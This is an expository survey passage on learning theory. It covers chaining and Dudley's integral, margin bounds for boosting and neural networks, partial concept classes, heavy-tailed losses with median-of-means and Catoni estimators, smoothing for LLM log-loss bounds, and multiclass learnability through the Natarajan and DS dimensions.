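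A bounded class has uniform convergence exactly when its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every positive scale. If only the dimension d at one scale γ is known, an error of about γ may remain however large the sample. In *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) proved that order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough for an error of γ + ε. Earlier bounds either had extra logarithmic factors or replaced γ with a larger multiple of it.

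### Covering numbers and chaining

A cover of radius r is a finite list of vectors such that every function's outputs on the sample are within root-mean-square distance r of some vector on the list. The covering number N(r) is the length of the shortest such list. For rules that output 0 or 1, Haussler proved in 1995 that ln N(r) is at most d·ln(C/r²) for a constant C, however large the sample.

The simplest way to use a cover is to apply Massart's lemma to its vectors and add r for the approximation error. Making r as small as √(d/n) raises ln N(r) to order d·ln(n/d), so the bound on Rad still has a logarithmic factor.

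Chaining removes it by approximating each rule in stages, with covers of radius 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and applying Massart's lemma to the corrections between stages. At radius 2⁻ⁱ, the corrections have a size of at most 3·2⁻ⁱ, and the logarithm of their number is of order d·i. Each stage therefore contributes order 2⁻ⁱ·√(di/n). There are many fine corrections, but they are so small that the total stays at order √(d/n). Dudley's integral expresses the same calculation for outputs between 0 and 1 and any α > 0:

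Rad ≤ 4α + (12/√n) · ∫ √(ln N(r)) dr, with r running from α to 1

The agnostic sample size without a logarithm given earlier comes from this integral, but Massart's lemma gives better bounds at practical sample sizes. Even with C = 1, the integral gives about 15·√(d/n), which is smaller than the bound from Massart's lemma and the growth function only when n/d has nearly 200 digits.

The coefficient 4 matters when no covers exist below some radius α, because more data can't reduce the term it multiplies. Alon and colleagues lowered the coefficient to 1, the best possible value, by choosing the covers jointly so that successive approximations move closer together.

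### Voting classifiers

AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in the 1990s, trains simple filters one after another, giving more weight to messages that earlier filters got wrong. It then combines all the filters in a weighted vote. The vote's margin on a message is the share of the weight on the right label minus the share on the wrong one. In 1998 Schapire and colleagues reported that accuracy on new data often kept improving as AdaBoost added filters, even after the vote classified every training message correctly. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) builds on their explanation that large margins lead to low risk.

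The averaging rule shows why adding more filters to a vote need not do harm. A vote is a weighted average, so the class of all votes has the same Rademacher complexity as the class of simple filters. However many filters are combined, the ramp argument then gives a complexity term of order √(d/n)/γ, where d is the VC dimension of the class of simple filters.

A faster rate is possible if every training margin is large. Suppose each simple filter has a weighted error of at most 1/2 − γ. After ln(n)/γ² rounds, every training margin exceeds γ/2. With γ = 0.1 and n = 100,000, this takes 1,152 rounds. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, proved that the risk is then at most of order

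d·ln(nγ²/d) / (nγ²) + ln(1/δ) / n

For d = 10, the first term is 4.6%, ignoring constants. An earlier lower bound matches the formula over a wide range of d, γ and n.

The proof uses a small ghost sample made up entirely of mistakes. If a vote has training margins above γ but a risk of at least ε, it misclassifies all of m new messages with probability at least εᵐ. In the pooled sample, the vote then separates these m messages, with margins of 0 or less, from n messages with margins above γ. By the argument used above for fat-shattering, the sets that votes can separate in this way have VC dimension at most of order d/γ². By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, votes can therefore separate only a tiny fraction of all possible sets of m messages in this way. Høgsgaard credits the idea to interactions with ChatGPT 5.5.

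Other boosting methods can avoid AdaBoost's logarithmic factor. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* shows that a majority vote of three large-margin classifiers achieves the optimal expected error. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) gives an asymptotically tight bound for a finite set of simple filters, and this bound also allows some training margins to fall below γ.

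### A norm-based bound for neural networks

For a network with one output per label, the margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. The margin alone is not very informative, because doubling all the weights of a ReLU network without biases scales up every margin without changing any decision. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) therefore treats normalizing the margin by the weights as essential to a valid bound.

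Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky normalize by the network's spectral complexity. Let sᵢ be the largest factor by which layer i's weights can stretch an input, and bᵢ the sum of the lengths of its units' weight vectors. For a ReLU network with L layers, the spectral complexity is

K = (s₁·s₂·…·s_L) · ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

For inputs of length 1, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the risk is at most the share of training examples with margin below γ, plus a term of order K/(γ√n) and a confidence term. The proof builds a cover for each layer, accounts for how much later layers amplify the approximation errors, and applies Dudley's integral.

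They tested the bound on AlexNet, an image classifier, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs with true or random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but after normalization the margins with random labels were clearly smaller, as expected for a harder task. The product of the sᵢ kept growing during training after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed the growth.

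Later tests were less favourable. Nagarajan and Kolter found in 2019 that bounds of this kind can increase with the number of training examples, even as test error falls. Jiang and colleagues trained over 10,000 convolutional networks for a 2020 comparison of complexity measures. A measure based on the product of spectral norms, similar to this one, was strongly negatively correlated with generalization.

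The bound is also far too large to plan with. In the version with explicit constants, the complexity term is 72·ln(2 × width)·ln n·K/(γ√n). For the earlier three-layer mail filter with 100 features, two outputs and no biases, K is at least 5.2 times the product of the sᵢ, and no margin can exceed 1.42 times that product. At n = 100,000, the term is therefore at least 50, whatever the weights are. It can't fall below 1 unless n exceeds 800 million.

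### Margin assumptions as partial concept classes

The bounds above measure the margin on the sample. Engineers might instead assume in advance that no mail falls near the boundary. *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) expresses such assumptions through partial rules, which are undefined on some inputs. In the realizable setting, D produces only inputs on which some partial rule is defined and correct.

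A class of partial rules shatters a set only if, for every labelling of the set, the class contains a rule that is defined on every point and produces that labelling. For linear rules with margin γ on inputs of length at most 1, the VC dimension is at most of order 1/γ² in any number of dimensions, whereas for ordinary half-spaces it grows with the number of dimensions.

For partial rules, which can leave some inputs undefined, finite VC dimension is still equivalent to learnability, but uniform convergence and ERM can fail. Suppose there are a million possible messages, and the class contains every rule that labels half of them "fine" and leaves the rest undefined. The class has VC dimension 0, and a filter that labels every message "fine" makes no mistakes. Let D be uniform over the half that one rule covers, and count an undefined output as an error. After 1,000 examples, some other rule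 in the class covers every message seen so far but no other message that D can produce. ERM may return that rule, because its empirical risk is 0, even though its risk is at least 99.8%.

Here the engineers can switch to a class that contains only the filter that passes everything. Alon and colleagues constructed a partial class of VC dimension 1 for which no such switch works, because for any class of ordinary rules, some ERM algorithm over that class fails. Their learner combines sample compression with a variant of the one-inclusion graph, and uses the whole sample to classify each new message.

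In the agnostic setting, their sample size was of order (d·ln²(d/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε². In November 2026 Zou, in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, reduced it to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

which matches the lower bound. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the squared logarithm had multiplied the main term by about 85. ChatGPT-6 Astra produced the first draft of the paper.

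Zou extends Rademacher complexity to partial rules by counting an undefined output as a miss whichever random label is drawn, and proves by chaining that the complexity is at most of order √(d/n). This bound doesn't imply uniform convergence, because the symmetrization proof relies on a sign change that has no effect on undefined outputs. To label a new message, Zou's learner flips a random share of the training labels, between none and half. It then compares the fewest errors any rule makes if the message is bad with the fewest if it is fine, and averages the difference over all possible flips. The comparison uses the real labels when none are flipped and purely random labels when half are, so the average links the learner's error to both the best rule's error and the complexity. The remaining steps follow the agnostic learner of Mathiasen and colleagues. Calculating the average exactly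 takes exponentially many steps.

### How these bounds go wrong in use

The linear margin bound holds for a γ and a weight limit fixed before the data arrive. To choose γ after seeing the margins, the engineers can divide the failure probability δ in advance among the values γ = 1/k, as they did earlier among rules, giving each value a share of δ/(k(k+1)). For γ = 0.1, this raises the risk bound only from 6.7% to 6.9%. Without the correction, the stated 95% confidence is unjustified. Weight limits chosen after training need the same kind of correction. The network bound already includes one for the margin, the size of the data and two norms per layer.

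It is a more serious error to apply the linear bound to features learned from the same data. If engineers train a network and then apply the bound to its final layer, using the last hidden layer as features, those features already depend on the labels. Training can spread the two groups of messages apart until the margins look large, even if the labels are random. The linear bound is valid if the features come from separate data. Otherwise, the complexity measure has to cover the whole network.

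Deleting training messages close to the boundary also invalidates the bound, because the remaining sample no longer comes from D and its margins don't show how often future mail will fall close to the boundary. If 2% of messages have margins below 0.1, they must stay in the sample, where they add 0.02 to the bound and raise it from 6.7% to 8.7%.

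## When the loss has no upper limit

The guarantees so far assume a loss between 0 and 1, or at least one with a known maximum. Many common losses have no maximum, including the squared, absolute and cross-entropy losses that *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lists. The mail filter's loss would also have no maximum if the engineers measured each mistake in dollars, because a fraudulent email that gets through can cost any amount.

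### Where the proofs used the limit

Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the range of the loss, so it is infinite when the loss is unbounded. McDiarmid's inequality also needs a limit on how far one example can move the gap between risk and empirical risk. In *Learning without Concentration*, Mendelson (2014) points to the contraction rule as another obstacle, because it requires the slope of the loss to be bounded. The squared loss gets steeper as the error grows, so it meets this requirement only if the errors are bounded.

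The upper limit on the loss can't simply be dropped. Suppose a message causes a loss of M dollars with probability 1/(2n) and no loss otherwise. A sample of n messages contains no losses with probability (1 − 1/(2n))ⁿ, or about 61%, and the empirical risk is then 0. The true risk is M/(2n). For n = 10,000, that is $50 per message if M is a million and $50,000 if M is a billion. A sample with no losses looks the same in both cases, so no formula based only on the sample, δ and the complexity of the class can give a valid bound, even for a single filter.

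### Assumptions about large losses

Every assumption that replaces the upper limit restricts how often large losses occur. A loss is sub-Gaussian if the chance of exceeding its mean by t falls at least as fast as for a normal distribution, roughly as exp(−ct²). Averages then behave much as they do for bounded losses. A sub-exponential loss may have a tail that falls only as exp(−ct), as the squared loss does when prediction errors are normally distributed. With sub-exponential losses, small deviations of the average are as unlikely as in the sub-Gaussian case, but large ones are more likely.

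A finite variance is a much weaker assumption that allows heavy tails, where the chance of a loss above t falls only as a power of t. But it still limits how much losses absent from the sample can add to the risk. If the standard deviation is 1 and n = 10,000, the loss M in the example above can be at most about 141, and it adds only 0.007 to the risk.

Some guarantees need only a finite p-th moment (the average of the loss raised to the power p) for some p between 1 and 2, so the variance may be infinite. The error then falls as n^−(1−1/p), where n is the number of examples. For p = 1.5 this is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) show in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* that no mean estimator has a better rate. *Generalization Bounds via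 Vector-Valued Lₚ Correlation Vα* (2026) gives the same rate for the average gap between a learned rule's risk and its empirical risk.

The engineers can't check these assumptions from the sample alone. In the example, every loss is 0 in 61% of samples, so the estimated variance is 0 whatever M is.

### Large losses can only raise the average

If losses are never negative, one huge loss in the sample makes the empirical risk too high. The average is unlikely to fall far below the true risk, because many examples would have to have low losses at once. Upper bounds on the true risk can therefore be much tighter than one might expect for heavy-tailed losses.

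Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, derive such a bound from VC theory. The risk of a rule is the area under the curve that shows, for each t, the probability of a loss above t. "The loss exceeds t" is a yes-or-no event, so the class of all such events, over all rules and all t, has a growth function Π. The usual margin is no help, because adding the same error at every t up to infinity gives an infinite total. Cortes and colleagues instead use a relative deviation bound, in which the error is proportional to the square root of the event's probability and so shrinks as t grows. Beyond a certain t they ignore the sample and limit the remaining area through the second moment. Let S(h) be the average squared loss of h over D. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

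R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √S(h) · ε · ( ½ + √(1 + ½·ln(1/ε)) ), where ε = 2·√( ln(4Π(2n)/δ) / n )

provided ε is below 1. If the events have VC dimension 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.14·√S(h). Vapnik had published bounds of this kind, but Cortes and colleagues concluded that the proofs in two of his books seem to be incorrect, and supplied new ones. Their results also apply to importance weighting, which corrects for a change in distribution by giving more weight to examples that have become more common. The weights can be arbitrarily large, even for common distributions.

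The bound requires an assumed limit on S(h). Cortes and colleagues also give a version that uses the average squared loss on the sample, but it only limits how far the empirical risk can exceed the risk.

Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, extend the Rademacher bound in the same way. If S(h) ≤ S for all rules, then with probability at least 1 − δ

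R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + 2·Rad(losses) + √( 2S·ln(1/δ) / n )

where Rad is now an average over samples. They replace McDiarmid's condition with a one-sided one: a large new loss may lower the gap R(h) − Rₙ(h) by any amount, but nothing can raise the gap above R(h). For a single fixed filter, where Rad is 0, the risk is at most 0.053 above the plain average if S = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶. For a larger class, someone still has to show that Rad is small, which does not follow from the limit on S(h).

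### The small-ball method

Mendelson uses the same asymmetry to analyse ERM with the squared loss. Suppose a variable is 200 with probability 10⁻⁸ and otherwise 1, so the mean of its square is 1.0004. In a sample of 10,000 values, the average of the squares is never below 1, but about one such sample in 10,000 contains a 200, which raises the average to about 5.

Let f* be the best predictor in a convex class, f any other predictor in it and Y the number to be predicted. The squared loss of f minus that of f* is

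(f − f*)² + 2(f − f*)(f* − Y)

The sample average of this difference is at most 0 for the predictor that ERM returns. If the first term outweighs the second for every f far from f*, ERM must return a predictor near f*. So the proof needs only a lower bound on the first term.

The small-ball condition requires constants u and q above 0 such that, on at least a share q of inputs, any two predictors in the class differ by at least u times their root-mean-square difference. Almost every large sample then contains many inputs on which the two differ by at least that much. The condition holds, for example, if the fourth moment of every difference is at most three times the square of its second moment, as it is for a normal distribution. With u = ½, q is then at least 18.75%.

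Yes-or-no rules can violate the condition. If two filters disagree on a share p of mail, they differ by 1 on that share and by 0 on the rest, so q can't exceed p. Two age thresholds can disagree on arbitrarily little mail, so no positive q works for the whole class. *Learning bounded subsets of Lₚ* (2020) shows that limiting each predictor's moments doesn't ensure the condition either.

The second term, which contains the noise f* − Y, can still be heavy-tailed. In that case ERM may fail when high confidence is required, because a few extreme values of Y can pull it towards a bad predictor.

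### Median-of-means

ERM also requires that the best rule's empirical risk not be far above its true risk, but a single large loss can raise it that far. If only the standard deviation σ is known, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the error of a plain average by σ/√(nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For σ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 10.

The bound is nearly exact. Suppose one message in 10 billion costs 100,000 dollars and the rest cost nothing, so that σ is about 1. Among samples of 10,000 messages, about one in a million contains a costly message, and the average cost in that sample is 10 dollars, while the true mean is 0.00001 dollars.

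The median-of-means estimator limits the influence of such a message. For the same σ, n and δ, it works as follows:

1. Split the sample into 8·ln(1/δ) blocks, rounded up. This gives 111 blocks of 90 messages, with ten left over.
2. Average the losses in each block. The standard deviation of a block average is 1/√90, or 0.105, so by Chebyshev's inequality each one is within 0.21 of the true mean with probability at least 3/4.
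3. Take the median of the 111 averages. It can be off by more than 0.21 only if at least half of the block averages are, when at most a quarter are expected to be. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−111/8), just under one in a million.

The median-of-means estimator splits the sample into blocks and takes the median of their average losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most σ·√(32·ln(1/δ)/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the loss and n is the sample size. A single message with a 100,000-dollar loss distorts only one block's average, so it has little effect on the median. Hoeffding's inequality applies even though the losses are unbounded, because the proof uses it only to limit the number of bad blocks, those whose averages are far from the true mean.

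At lower confidence, the plain average has the better guarantee. For δ = 0.05, Chebyshev's inequality bounds its error by 0.045, while the bound for median-of-means is 0.098. Median-of-means has the smaller bound when δ is below about 0.006.

### Catoni's estimator

The plain average is the number y for which the differences Xᵢ − y add up to 0. Catoni's estimator is the y for which the values ψ(α(Xᵢ − y)) add up to 0, where ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x). Near 0, ψ(x) is almost equal to x, but for large x it grows only logarithmically. In the example, α is about 0.054, so the 100,000-dollar message contributes 16.5 to the sum instead of about 5,400. It moves the estimate by 0.03 dollars, whereas it moves the plain average by 10 dollars.

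The engineers need δ and an upper limit on the variance to set α. Median-of-means requires only δ, although they need σ to calculate its margin. The table also includes a version of the trimmed mean, which uses half of the sample to choose cut-offs and replaces more extreme values in the other half with those cut-offs. The figures are for n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and follow from the theorems in Lugosi and Mendelson's survey.

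| Estimator | Assumption | Error at most |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Normal distribution, σ = 1 | 0.049 |
| Plain average | σ = 1 | 10 |
| Median-of-means | σ = 1 | 0.21 |
| Trimmed mean | σ = 1 | 0.51 |
| Catoni's estimator | σ = 1, known in advance | 0.054 |

For any estimator, some distribution with σ = 1 leads to an error above 0.037 with probability at least 10⁻⁶. Lugosi and Mendelson also show that these methods have to be tuned to δ, because no single estimator has an error of order σ·√(ln(1/δ)/n) over a wide range of δ when the only assumption is finite variance.

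### Learning with robust estimates

Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2014), in *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses*, calculate Catoni's estimate of the risk for every rule and choose the rule with the lowest estimate. For a finite class, a union bound is enough to control the errors of all the estimates at once. With 1,000 filters, a variance of at most 1 for each, and the same n and δ, every estimate is within 0.066 of the true risk, so the chosen filter's excess risk is at most 0.13. For plain averages, a union bound with Chebyshev's inequality would give a margin of 316 instead of 0.066. The paper also extends the method to infinite classes by chaining, and *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* (2023) adapts it to losses with infinite variance.

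For the squared loss, it can be better to compare predictors directly. In *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments*, Lugosi and Mendelson (2016) compare predictors in pairs, and one beats another if its average squared loss is lower on most blocks. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the Y² term, so extreme values of Y do less harm. The procedure uses a separate part of the sample to identify pairs that are too similar to compare, and a final round chooses among the predictors that have not lost.

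Linear regression on d features under weak moment assumptions illustrates the benefit of the tournament. The best general guarantee for ERM is an error of order (σ/δ)·√(d/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The tournament has an error of order σ·√(d/n), and its probability of failure falls exponentially with d.

In *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025) prove that median-of-means can be accurate for a whole infinite class at once, assuming only a finite p-th moment for some p above 1 and at most 2. Their proof swaps block averages between the real sample and a ghost sample, where earlier proofs swapped single examples. It replaces the class with a finite one that only has to match most block averages, so a few blocks with enormous values do not matter. For p = 2, the sample size is of order (σ²/ε²)(ln(1/δ)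 + ln N), where N is the size of the finite class. The constants are very large. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires at least 72 billion examples.

### Clipping the loss

A simpler remedy is to clip the loss, counting any value above a limit B as B. All the earlier theorems then apply, with margins B times as large, but they bound the average clipped loss, which leaves out the part of each loss above B.

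Clipping the loss can reverse the ranking of two filters. Suppose filter 1 causes a loss of one dollar on 1% of messages, and filter 2 causes a loss of a million dollars on one message in 100,000. Their risks are 0.01 and 10 dollars per message. Clipping each loss at 100 dollars changes the risks to 0.01 and 0.001 dollars, so a learner that minimizes the clipped loss chooses filter 2, whose true risk is a thousand times higher.

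The full risk can be bounded again if the second moment of the loss is at most S. The part of a loss L above B is never more than L²/(4B), so clipping losses at B lowers the risk by at most S/(4B), which is 0.083 when S = 1 and B = 3. With the same n and δ as before, Hoeffding's margin for one fixed filter is 0.081. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is therefore at most 0.164 above the average clipped loss on the sample.

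If the engineers care mainly about the worst cases, clipping removes the large losses they want to measure. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a fixed worst fraction of cases. For the worst 1% of messages, filter 2's CVaR is 1,000 dollars before clipping and 0.10 after. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) describes learning guarantees for CVaR under heavy tails as largely open.

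Another option is a loss that grows more slowly. *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (2014) explains that the squared loss makes outliers worse because it grows so quickly. Under the absolute loss, an error of 1,000 counts as 1,000 instead of a million. But the best prediction under the absolute loss is the median outcome, rather than the mean as under the squared loss, and for rare, large costs the median may be 0.

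### The log-loss of language models

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its log-loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. As that probability approaches 0, the loss grows without limit.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) deals with this by prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities p with a uniform prediction over the vocabulary of V tokens:

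(1 − α)·p + α/V

With smoothing, no token has a probability below α/V, so the loss is at most log₂(V/α). For V = 50,000 and α = 0.01, this limit is 22.3 bits. Without smoothing, a token with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would have a loss of 99.7 bits. Smoothing adds at most 0.015 bits to the loss on any token.

For one fixed model and 10,000 independent documents, Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence is 0.0136 for a loss between 0 and 1, which scales to 0.30 bits per token for this loss. Dividing α by 1,000 would raise the margin to 0.44 bits. If a bound adds C times the maximum loss, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) recommends an α of about C/(1 + C), which is 0.013 when C is 0.0136. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) also tunes α, while *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*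 (2026) uses the same formula with a fixed α.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed model. The original model may give almost no probability to some rare but possible token, so its true log-loss may be far higher than its average on the sample. Generating text with the smoothed model would make the guarantee apply to the model in use, but with α = 0.01 that model would pick about one token in 100 at random from the whole vocabulary, or about five in a 500-token answer.

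## More than two labels, and problems that no dimension describes

Many classifiers choose among more than two labels. A mail service may sort each message into one of k folders, and a language model picks the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The 0–1 loss and the definition of PAC learning stay the same, but the VC dimension no longer applies, because it is defined by yes-or-no labellings.

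### The Natarajan dimension

In 1989 Natarajan extended shattering to more than two labels. A class Natarajan-shatters a set of messages if we can pick two different labels for each message such that the class produces every labeling that gives each message one of its two. The Natarajan dimension, Nat, is the size of the largest such set. With only two labels, it equals the VC dimension.

Suppose a filter uses two adjustable cut-offs to label mail "new", "recent" or "old" by the age of the sender's address. Take two messages, one from a 10-day-old address that can be labelled new or recent, and one from a 20-day-old address that can be labelled recent or old. The cut-offs can be set to produce all four combinations, so Nat is at least 2. Labels can only move forward as age increases, so for every combination to be possible, the later option for one message can't come after the earlier option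 for the next. Three messages would therefore need at least four labels, so Nat is exactly 2. With k labels, Nat is k − 1.

For a finite number of labels, a class is learnable exactly when Nat is finite. Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, give an agnostic sample size for ERM of order

(Nat·ln k + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

while the lower bound for all learners is the same without the factor ln k. The upper bound relies on another of Natarajan's measures, the graph dimension. This is the size of the largest set of messages with a reference labelling such that, for every subset, some rule agrees with the reference on exactly that subset. Agreement is a yes-or-no matter, so the VC theorems apply to it directly. The graph dimension is at most 4.67·log₂ k times Nat, or about 47 times for 1,000 labels. If the number of labels is unlimited, the graph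 dimension can be infinite even when Nat is 1.

### Learnable classes on which ERM fails

Daniely and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial class of rules. Suppose there are a million possible messages, and each rule has a list of some of them. The rule labels every message on its list with the list's name and every other message "none". Each possible list has its own name, so a single example labeled with a name reveals the whole rule.

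Let the correct rule be the one with the empty list, and let D be uniform. All 300 examples in a sample then have the label "none". One ERM learner returns the rule with the empty list unless the sample contains a name. Another returns the rule whose list contains every message missing from the sample. Neither makes any errors on the sample, but the second learner's rule is wrong on at least 99.97% of mail.

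The first learner succeeds on every realizable distribution. Its risk can exceed ε only if more than a fraction ε of the mail is on the correct list and the sample contains none of that mail. This happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so 300 examples are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Uniform convergence fails at this sample size, because for every sample some rule has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk close to 1. With infinitely many messages, uniform convergence fails at every sample size. With two labels, by contrast, every ERM learner succeeds on every learnable class.

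Sometimes no proper learner works. *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) keeps only the rules whose lists contain half of the messages. Suppose D is uniform over the 500,000 messages that are not on the correct list. A proper learner must return a list of 500,000 messages, but 300 examples identify at most 300 messages that don't belong on the correct list. If the correct list was chosen at random, a proper learner's risk will be about 50%. An improper learner can answer "none" for every message and make no mistakes. The infinite version of this class is learnable, but only by improper learners.

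### Pseudo-cubes and the DS dimension

The class of all lists is learnable and has Natarajan dimension 1. Natarajan asked whether every class with finite Natarajan dimension is learnable, and Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues proved in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (2022) that some are not. A class is learnable exactly when its Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension is finite. The DS dimension replaces the full set of combinations with a weaker structure.

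A pseudo-cube on d messages is a finite, nonempty set of labellings in which, for every labelling and every message, the set contains another labelling that differs from it only on that message. The DS dimension is the largest d for which the class produces a pseudo-cube on some d messages.

Suppose the first of two messages can go to folder A, B or C and the second to X, Y or Z, and the class produces six labellings:

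AX, BX, BY, CY, CZ, AZ

These form a pseudo-cube. AX, for example, differs from BX only in the first label and from AZ only in the second. But the class doesn't Natarajan-shatter the two messages. That would take four labellings such as AX, AY, BX and BY, and AY is missing. The DS dimension on these messages is 2, and the Natarajan dimension is 1.

Pseudo-cubes make learning hard because the labels of some messages never determine the label of another. If we draw one of the six labellings at random and reveal that the second message belongs in X, the first is equally likely to belong in A or B. In any pseudo-cube, a learner given all labels but one still has at least two equally likely candidates for the last, so it errs with probability at least one half. The coin argument behind the no-free-lunch theorem then gives a lower bound of order DS/ε.

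The argument needs a finite set, since we can't draw uniformly from an infinite one. Brukhim and colleagues describe a learnable class in which every rule has a neighbour in every direction, but no finite set of its labellings forms a pseudo-cube on two messages.

"A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability" (Brukhim et al., 2022) proves that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite. The paper's learner first finds a short list of labels for each message and then chooses from the list. The paper also constructs a class that has Natarajan dimension 1 but infinite DS dimension, so no learner can learn it. The construction uses high-dimensional relatives of triangulated surfaces. A small example has 54 triangles, which represent labellings of three messages, and 27 corners, which represent the labels.

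### The optimal sample size

Brukhim and colleagues' sample size was of order DS^1.5/ε, ignoring logarithms, so for DS = 100 it was about ten times the lower bound. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, Pabbaraju (2026) closed the gap by proving a conjecture that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz made in 2014.

The conjecture concerns the one-inclusion graph, which links labellings of n messages that differ on exactly one message. With more than two possible labels, one link can join more than two labellings. For any finite set of labellings, we count the messages in each labelling whose label could not be determined from the other labels, given that the labelling is in the set, and average these counts over the set. The largest average that the class allows on n messages is its density, μ(n). Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz showed that the best possible error rate on one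 hidden label is between μ(n)/(2n) and μ(n)/n.

A pseudo-cube on d messages has an average of d, because every label in it is uncertain when hidden. The conjecture was that μ(n) never exceeds a constant times DS, however large n is. Pabbaraju proved this with a constant of 1, using an algebraic description of classes with a given DS dimension that Hanneke and others had developed in *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026). The one-inclusion vote of Aden-Ali and colleagues already had a guarantee in terms of μ(n), so it follows that

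n ≥ 9.64·( DS + ln(2/δ) ) / ε

examples are enough in the realizable setting. This is the formula for two labels with DS in place of d. It matches the lower bound up to a constant, and the number of labels does not appear.

With two labels, the number of examples a sample compression scheme must keep depends only on d. Pabbaraju shows that with unlimited labels, order DS·log n examples are always enough and some classes need this many, so the number must grow with the sample size n.

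In list learning, the learner may return ℓ labels for each message and is wrong only if the correct one is missing. This can make an unlearnable class easy to learn. For example, if a class contains every way of sorting infinitely many messages into two folders, no learner can predict the folder of an unseen message, but a list of both folders is always right. *A Characterization of List Learnability* (2022) showed that the ℓ-DS dimension determines whether a class can be learned with lists of ℓ labels. In this dimension, every labelling in the pseudo-cube must have at least ℓ neighbours in each direction. Pabbaraju proved that the optimal realizable sample size again has the form (dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε for any list length.

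### Why the agnostic setting needs both dimensions

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, found that Nat still matters when no rule is perfect. Combined with Pabbaraju's result, their agnostic sample size is of order

DS/ε + (Nat + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do substantially better. If Nat = 10, DS = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, each dimension contributes 100,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A formula with DS/ε² would give 10 million.

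The factor 1/ε² comes from the biased coins in the agnostic lower bound, where each message has two likely labels and the best rule has to pick the likelier one on every message. Natarajan shattering guarantees such a rule for every combination of biases, but a pseudo-cube may lack one for some combinations, as the missing labelling AY shows. A large DS dimension alone therefore doesn't force the learner to identify many biased coins.

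Cohen and colleagues' learner handles the two difficulties separately. It first learns a menu of labels for each message, which takes on the order of DS/ε examples, and then chooses from the menus, which takes on the order of Nat/ε². The menu must contain the correct label on almost all messages that the best rule gets right. Because this condition concerns only correct predictions, the learner can meet it at the realizable rate. A menu that often contains the correct label may still fail the condition. Suppose a third of all mail belongs in folder 0, the rest is spread evenly over folders 1 to 1,000, and each rule sends all mail to one folder. A menu of folders 1 to 1,000 contains the correct label two thirds of the time, but a learner that can't tell the messages apart will choose correctly from it only 0.07% of the time. The best rule, which always answers 0, is right 33% of the time.

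*Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* adds the lowest risk L* to the formula. The optimal excess risk is about √(L*·Nat/n) + DS/n, so the DS term dominates when the best rule is nearly perfect.

### Several correct answers

Some inputs have several correct answers, such as a theorem with many proofs or a help-desk message with several acceptable replies. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that need to give only one correct answer when each input has at most ℓ of them. Training examples may show all the correct answers or only one, which is called a demonstration.

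Demonstrations can be much less informative than examples that show every acceptable reply. Suppose there are three replies. Under every rule except one, reply 1 is always acceptable, along with either reply 2 or reply 3, depending on the message. Under the exceptional rule, replies 2 and 3 are always acceptable and reply 1 never is. If examples show all acceptable replies, the learner needs only one to know whether to answer 1 or 2 from then on. But if the demonstrator never uses reply 1, the learner can't tell whether it is acceptable, and avoiding it would require learning an arbitrary pattern of 2s and 3s.

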